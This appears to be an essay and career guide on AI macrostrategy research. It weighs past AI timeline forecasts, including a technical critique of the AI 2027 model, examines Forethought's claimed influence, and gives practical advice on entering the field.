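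One respondent, who had worked at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy, agreed that Open Philanthropy's beliefs in about 2020 amounted to a median timeline of roughly 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin. But this respondent doubted that the figures had much effect on technical grants, because people prefer to act on scenarios with short timelines, which are easier to influence. Another respondent pointed to Karnofsky's 2016 post, which cited the chance of transformative AI within 20 years as a reason to give the cause such priority.

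In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036 and 50% by 2060. He later thought it more likely than not by about 2031, but he denied that poor predictions imply poor decisions. While running the AI work from 2016 to 2022, he had spent significant time asking what to do if transformative AI were only ten, five or three years away. He thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have been worse, because many of them wanted less policy work.

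The main witnesses all have an interest in the dispute, since MIRI had sought Open Philanthropy's money and several of Open Philanthropy's defenders had worked for it or taken its grants. Open Philanthropy denied having any "institutional view" on AI in *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, but that doesn't show who controlled the budget. Still, the replies make it hard to believe that grantmakers simply planned for 2050. A list of grants, sorted by the scenario each was meant for, would be better evidence than anyone's memory.

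Yudkowsky also argued that saying "I don't know" is better than giving a wrong number. Yet in 2017 he had bet, not very seriously, that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. One participant objected to judging jokes more leniently than 100-page reports. The objection seems right, since Cotra made her mistake easy to find by writing down her numbers.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that the median forecast of the lead author, Kokotajlo, had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The title therefore no longer matched his median when the scenario came out, though 2027 was still the single most likely year.

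Its timeline model extrapolated the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take humans. About 40% of the model's weight was on a curve where each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit within 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1), so the predicted task length becomes infinite.

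A computational physicist who went through the code in 2025 objected that, on this curve, today's abilities hardly matter. When someone changed the starting task length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date for superhuman coding was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The physicist also fitted a different accelerating curve to the same data about equally well, and it gave a task length of a few months in 2030, where the original type of curve gave infinity. The forecast's write-up also described fitting a curve to benchmark scores, but the simulation never used that curve.

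Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland accepted several of the corrections and paid the critic $500, but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Their forecasts have since moved both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median forecast for full coding automation went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project was calling the reliance on task length a huge weakness, partly because people disagree so much about the shape of the curve. It added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on company revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they admit they may have unconsciously leaned towards what they already believed.

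The scenario's early predictions have held up fairly well. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put quantitative progress at about 65% of the predicted pace:

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on a software-engineering benchmark by mid-year | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation by June | Reached by October |
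| Rivals 3 to 9 months behind the leader | About 0 to 2 months |

For 2026, the August update put the pace at 70% to 90%. It rated the early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate and the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss, because China hadn't merged its AI projects as the story described. The new figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 65%, because the update dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the 2025 benchmark scores.

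Other forecasters have been too cautious. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, reported that a January forecast of task length already looked too conservative by early March.

*AI 2027* has made predictions that could fail, and some did. Its most important claim, that a rapid takeoff will follow once coding is automated, hasn't yet passed a test. Someone who expected fast, steady progress without a takeoff could have made most of the same predictions for 2025. Outsiders have also started to grade forecasts like these. The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* and *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which covers another essay that forecast AGI by 2027, both state in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

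### Tracing the influence

Work that nobody can yet show to be right might still be useful, and its supporters point to several cases where people acted on it. 80,000 Hours credits Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman with pioneering the idea that AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and notes that AI welfare is now on the agenda at Anthropic. But the company took up only the general topic, and the link to the two researchers is plausible but weak. Philosophers had discussed the moral standing of robots since at least the 1960s, and people would have asked the question anyway once chatbots talked about their feelings.

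Influence is easier to trace in the United Nations case. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, and the Secretary-General's office then invited him to advise it. He contributed to a UN report that called for AI regulation, new institutions to govern existential risks, and a lab to monitor long-term issues. But 80,000 Hours claims only that these proposals were "in keeping with" Ord's ideas, and a report's recommendations may never be carried out. The pandemic had also just given governments their own reasons to think about global catastrophe.

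Forethought says that its research on AI-enabled coups has contributed to AI companies' plans and that it advises their staff on the subject, but it doesn't name any measure that a company adopted. The change it documents best is at 80,000 Hours, which told Forethought that its work was a main influence on its new ranking of problems, which puts extreme concentration of power second. This influence is real, but 80,000 Hours is a close ally, since MacAskill co-founded both organisations. Ethan Perez, a safety researcher, wrote that Forethought had opened up several new areas for his own work, though his statement isn't specifically about coups.

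One critic complains that in six years the earlier Forethought Foundation found no new, practical and promising way to improve the long-term future. This is a single opinion, not a survey of the foundation's output, and much of the foundation's work was supporting academics. Finding such a way is still a fair standard for the present Forethought, which lists good ideas that nobody acts on among its most likely causes of failure.

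Influence can also do harm. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) warned that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. 80,000 Hours raises this example even though it counts against its own side. It links the book to a US population commission under President Nixon, to Indian policies that made water, ration cards and medical care depend on sterilisation, and to China's one-child policy. 80,000 Hours considers the fears wildly overblown and the measures unnecessary and often very harmful. The claim that the book influenced these policies deserves as much suspicion as claims of good influence, since India had run a family-planning programme since 1952.

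A checkable prediction protects people only if somebody checks it and the decision-makers care about the result. Ehrlich's forecast was falsifiable, and it had already failed by around 1980, when China introduced the one-child policy anyway.

Adoption is poor evidence that an idea is true, because the people who adopt it usually can't test it any better than its author could, and a vivid but false idea may persuade them as easily as a true one. Endorsers also rely on each other's judgment. Neel Nanda, who made a grant to Forethought, wrote that he hadn't engaged much with its work and was relying partly on people he respects. It's also hard to tell whether an adopted idea helped. If companies adopt safeguards against a coup and none happens, the safeguards may have worked, or there may never have been a threat.

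### A checklist for reading a macrostrategy paper

1. Is the main conclusion a dated forecast, a conditional model or a conceptual argument? Look for the kind of error that could sink that kind of claim.
2. What does the author expect to see in the next year or two, and would someone who rejects the conclusion expect the same?
3. Which input moves the answer most, and did anyone measure it? Change it within reason and see what happens.
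4. Does the model reproduce the past, and does another equation fit just as well?
5. If the author multiplies probabilities, does each one assume the earlier steps, and are there other routes to the outcome?
6. Has a critic who rejects the premises reviewed it, and what did the author change?
7. If the paper is wrong, how much harm would its advice do, and could anyone undo it?
8. If the author claims influence, who decided what, and what else was pushing them that way?

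## Whether to make it a career, and how to start

The field's mixed record doesn't settle whether it needs more people, since a field might do badly partly because hardly anyone works in it. Forethought's case for more researchers rests on four premises:

1. AI may soon compress a century of technological change into a few years.
2. Many of the problems this causes would remain even if every AI system did what its developers intended.
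3. Few people study those problems.
4. People can't leave all of them for later, more capable AI to solve.

### How strong the premises are

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* supports the claim about speed with a short calculation. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power needed to run an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would allow 25 times as many copies to run each year. Even in their moderate scenario, where AI doesn't speed up its own development, AI research effort grows at least twelvefold a year for a decade.

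In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse note that more research effort need not bring proportionally more progress, and they expect smaller gains in fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development. They put the odds of an intelligence explosion this century at better than even, and think one could quite plausibly start in the next ten years. They compare preparation to home insurance, which people have to buy before they see smoke. Drafting a contingency plan takes a government little effort, but someone choosing this career would be committing several years of work.

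The claim that many of the problems lie outside alignment is fairly easy to accept. If some AI systems deserved political representation, giving each copy a vote would hand most of the power to whichever system copied itself fastest, even if its developers had aligned it well. A country with a temporary technical lead might also reach the Solar System's resources first and use them to become permanently dominant without attacking anyone.

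MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people should leave some problems for later. Searching by hand for new drugs makes little sense if AI will soon do it far better. Their best example of a problem to work on now is a deal between the United States and China to share power after superintelligence. A country with a 20% chance of winning the race would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Both countries therefore have a reason to sign before anyone knows who will win, but the winner will have no reason to sign afterwards, however good AI advice has become. Treaties also take years to negotiate, and most of the officials and chief executives in charge when superintelligence arrives will have got their jobs before then.

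This is a good argument for starting some work early, but much of that work is for diplomats and lawyers. A macrostrategy researcher can help by noticing the deadline. Once enough people know about it, a competent draft treaty may be more useful than another strategy paper.

### How scarce researchers are

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the wider set of challenges "alarmingly neglected". Vaintrob guessed in late 2025 that about 50 people were giving this kind of work significant attention, but warned that the figure could easily be too low because the field has no shared language. Forethought had nine staff at the time, six of them researchers. In 2026 80,000 Hours thought there were "probably only dozens" of people doing dedicated macrostrategy research relevant to AI. Both estimates of the field's size are guesses by people who would like it to grow.

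By November 2026 Forethought had grown from six researchers to nine. Neither Vaintrob nor Moorhouse was on the staff list, so some of the new researchers replaced people who had left.

Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gave two budgets for 2026, $4.1 million for about 13 full-time staff or $5.1 million for about 16. Both come to roughly $320,000 per post, including overheads. Forethought had enough money to last until mid-December 2026 on the smaller budget, and wanted another $3.9 million to fund the larger one until June 2027. It had raised $5.2 million in the previous 12 months. The 14 people on the November 2026 list are closer to the smaller plan, though that could be because of departures as much as a lack of money.

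A shortage of researchers is different from a shortage of posts. Forethought's director, Max Dalton, wrote in a late 2025 appeal, *Forethought has room for more funding*, that the group might soon have more people it wanted to hire than money to hire them. When money limits the number of posts, a candidate who gets one displaces somebody else, and adds only the difference between their work and what the other person would have done in the post.

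The shortage looks more real among senior researchers. Forethought was offering £10,000 for a recommendation that led it to a senior fellow it wouldn't otherwise have hired. One of its researchers wrote that progress depended less on extra people to write up ideas than on people with "crisp, opinionated takes" about what is important. So the field probably needs people who already have an original research agenda, but it is much less clear that it needs bright graduates who want to be given one.

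### Whether the field is small for a reason

Effective altruists often assume that a newcomer's contribution is inversely proportional to the number of people already in a field. On that assumption, joining a field of 50 people does 100 times as much good as joining an equally important and tractable field of 5,000. But if progress in the small field is 100 times harder, the advantage disappears, and that difficulty may be why the field stayed small.

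Nobody seems to know how much harder it is. Early on at Forethought, Vaintrob spent a while roughly comparing this work with technical AI safety, and now considers the attempt "pretty misguided". Dalton calls Forethought a "high variance bet" and says that its impact is hard to estimate numerically.

There is some evidence that progress is possible. MacAskill, who attended the seminars for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013, told 80,000 Hours that he had moved into this area partly because early work on misaligned AI turned out to matter so much. That work was a success, but people picked it out in hindsight, and the Future of Humanity Institute worked on many other topics in the same years. 80,000 Hours also points out that people now work on a wider range of AI risks, including engineered pandemics and the gradual loss of human influence, partly because of macrostrategy research.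 This shows that the research can redirect effort, but not whether the new effort reduces any risk.

Endorsements don't help much, because nearly all come from a small group of people and organisations with ties to one another. Forethought's donation page carries four testimonials. Kokotajlo runs a neighbouring organisation and wrote that he would probably want to work at Forethought if he weren't at his own organisation. Carlsmith was Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, and Forethought lists him among its outside collaborators. Nanda had given Forethought a grant, and the fourth endorser works at Longview Philanthropy, which recommends Forethought to donors. Two of Forethought's staff are also trustees of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), another employer in the field. 80,000 Hours, whose guide recommends the career, shares a founder with Forethought.

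These people may well be right, and they know the work better than most outsiders do. But they read the same papers and attend the same seminars, so their five favourable opinions are much weaker evidence than five independent ones would be. Coefficient Giving recommends Forethought to donors, but its main funding partner, Good Ventures, decided that Forethought didn't fit its preferences, and Dalton couldn't say why.

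### Whether known risks should come first

Some once-speculative dangers have begun to appear, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and disputes between governments and companies over who controls AI. It can seem odd to spend a career on the rights of digital minds or the ownership of asteroids while people are still working out how to survive.

80,000 Hours replies that nobody knows which risks will turn out to be the most urgent, so the world should spread its efforts across them, with some people looking further ahead. This is a reasonable plan for a whole community, but it doesn't tell any one person what to work on. If 50 people is already about the right number, a 51st should do something else. The choice also depends on what else a person could do. An engineer who could build better monitoring for AI agents gives up a lot by writing about space governance, while a philosopher with no taste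 for experiments may give up very little.

### Whether AI will soon do it better

MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that AI could significantly improve on their own kind of research before an intelligence explosion is over. That concession became more important in October 2026, when OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, along with a computer-checkable version. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. These proofs make it hard to argue that macrostrategy is safe from automation because it takes originality.

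A better reason to expect a delay is that most strategic arguments can't be checked the way proofs can. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, suggested a possible mechanism in its *ForeWord* newsletter the same month. Some models now keep improving when they get far more computing power for a task than they ever had for one in training. Tillman thinks this probably works best where a model can recognise small steps forward, as in mathematics or hacking. But he expects it to spread as models get better at noticing subtle differences in quality.

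So the gap may not last. It also doesn't show that people are good at macrostrategy, because human researchers lack feedback too.

The risk of being replaced by AI depends on the research question. It is higher for somebody working on a general theory of good futures than for somebody working on a treaty that governments will sign in 2027. People can also do useful work now to prepare for AI researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest preparing well-scoped questions and good data, because getting competent AI help even a few months sooner could be very valuable during an intelligence explosion.

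The timing also affects how to train. If Kokotajlo's median forecast is about right, AI will match top human experts at nearly everything before someone starting a doctorate now finishes it. Anyone who takes such forecasts seriously should prefer a route that produces useful work within a year. Someone who doesn't has time for a doctorate, but also less reason to think the field is urgent.

### What the job is like

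Most of the detailed accounts of the work come from Forethought's staff, several of whom wrote theirs to encourage applicants during the late-2025 hiring round. The staff are frank about the drawbacks, but their accounts don't include anyone who quit because they hated the work.

The attraction is that researchers mostly choose their own projects but still have colleagues to think with. Two of them will often stand at a whiteboard trying to make sense of something confusing, and Dalton gives the researchers he manages detailed feedback every week. One researcher, who had spent a couple of years doing independent AI governance research, thought their work had become much better after joining, partly because they no longer had to work hard to find the next project. According to Forethought, most staff work about 40 hours a week. It prefers researchers to work from Oxford or Berkeley but also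 accepts remote workers.

The freedom to choose what to work on brings its own pressures. Vaintrob felt drawn towards projects colleagues would approve of, even without anyone asking. Another researcher found that being free to work on the most important question left no excuse for working on anything else. The job also doesn't teach a well-defined set of skills the way a doctorate or a software job does. The new fellow who missed empirical research also mentioned the "unclear prospects of getting anywhere".

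The team's views are also correlated. Staff disagree about plenty of things, including the risk of AI takeover and whether AI systems should have rights. But one staff member thought it would be frustrating to hire people with very different basic assumptions, such as proponents of Narayanan and Kapoor's view of "AI as normal technology", though they would happily have invited such people for a week. Others wanted to go further, and one had a shortlist of recruits that included someone who doesn't believe in an intelligence explosion. A newcomer who shares the group's assumptions will find the work easier but will probably add less to it.

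### Security, and where the job leads

Jobs in this field don't last long. The Future of Humanity Institute hired researchers on short contracts and offered an extension to about 30% of them. That let it take chances on unusual people, but the researchers bore the risk. Sandberg admits that the institute also sometimes misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take what it said, and put too little effort into its relationship with the faculty that employed its staff. When that relationship failed, the researchers' good work didn't protect their jobs.

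Forethought isn't part of a university, so it avoids this danger, but it depends on donors instead. It had funding for about a year both at its launch in March 2025 and that autumn.

One way to leave macrostrategy research is to join an AI company. Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models, including the document that sets out how they should behave. People can also work on this question outside the company, and Forethought had put AI character on its own research list for 2026. Carlsmith can help write the words that go into training, whereas an outside researcher can only offer advice. But the outsider is freer to say that the whole approach is wrong, because an employee has a financial interest in the company and good reason to be careful about criticising it in public. Carlsmith took the job while believing that the technology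 such companies are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, which many people would consider a reason not to join.

He also had years of widely read reports behind him. A junior researcher can't count on the same offer.

### How to start

Posts are scarce enough that nobody should quit a job before testing whether they like the work. The cheapest steps come first:

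1. Spend 10 to 20 hours on one question. 80,000 Hours recommends a trial of this length and doesn't expect any great discoveries from it. Choose something narrow that bears on a decision, such as whether the next space treaty should restrict missions beyond the Solar System. Write down a guess at the start and see what changes it.
2. Publish the result, on a personal blog or on a forum that people in the field read. A short post with a definite claim will attract more useful replies than a long survey.
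3. Ask for criticism. Send the piece to a few researchers with a specific question about its weakest step, and also to somebody who rejects the premises. If nobody can find the time to reply, that says little about the work, since there are so few people to ask.
4. Try a fellowship. MATS's *Forethought* stream offers mentoring on topics such as power concentration, takeoff speeds and deals with AI systems. 80,000 Hours also suggests programmes run by Constellation, the Future Impact Group and Foresight, and CLR takes summer research fellows.
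5. Apply for posts, and for neighbouring ones at the same time. In August 2026 the only vacancy with a deadline on Forethought's careers page was in operations, though researchers could send a general expression of interest. Coefficient Giving accepts these too.

In its late-2025 advertisement, *(Senior) Research Fellow*, Forethought asked senior candidates for a strong record of original research, their own view of what matters most, and the ability to make progress without guidance. Junior candidates needed strong quantitative and conceptual reasoning and a history of getting obsessed with a project and doing it well. Junior fellows could expect to spend 20% to 50% of their time exploring their own directions. UK salaries were normally £130,000 to £150,000 for senior fellows and £80,000 to £105,000 for junior ones. Forethought also offered visiting posts of 3 to 12 months, which would suit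 an academic on sabbatical.

Jobs outside academia don't require a particular degree. According to 80,000 Hours, candidates need to write well, understand AI, and have what researchers call taste, a sense of which questions matter. MacAskill would especially like to see people who know the empirical details well, which he considers a gap in the team's skills and his own.

The trial project should also show whether another path would be better. Somebody who spent most of the 20 hours wishing they could run an experiment will probably be happier in technical safety research. Somebody who kept wondering which official could act on the answer could consider AI governance, where researchers have more contact with policymakers. Both fields offer more concrete questions and faster feedback, and 80,000 Hours suggests trying one of them before applying for macrostrategy posts. Somebody who enjoyed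 the subject but not the research could still work for one of these organisations as a research manager or in operations.
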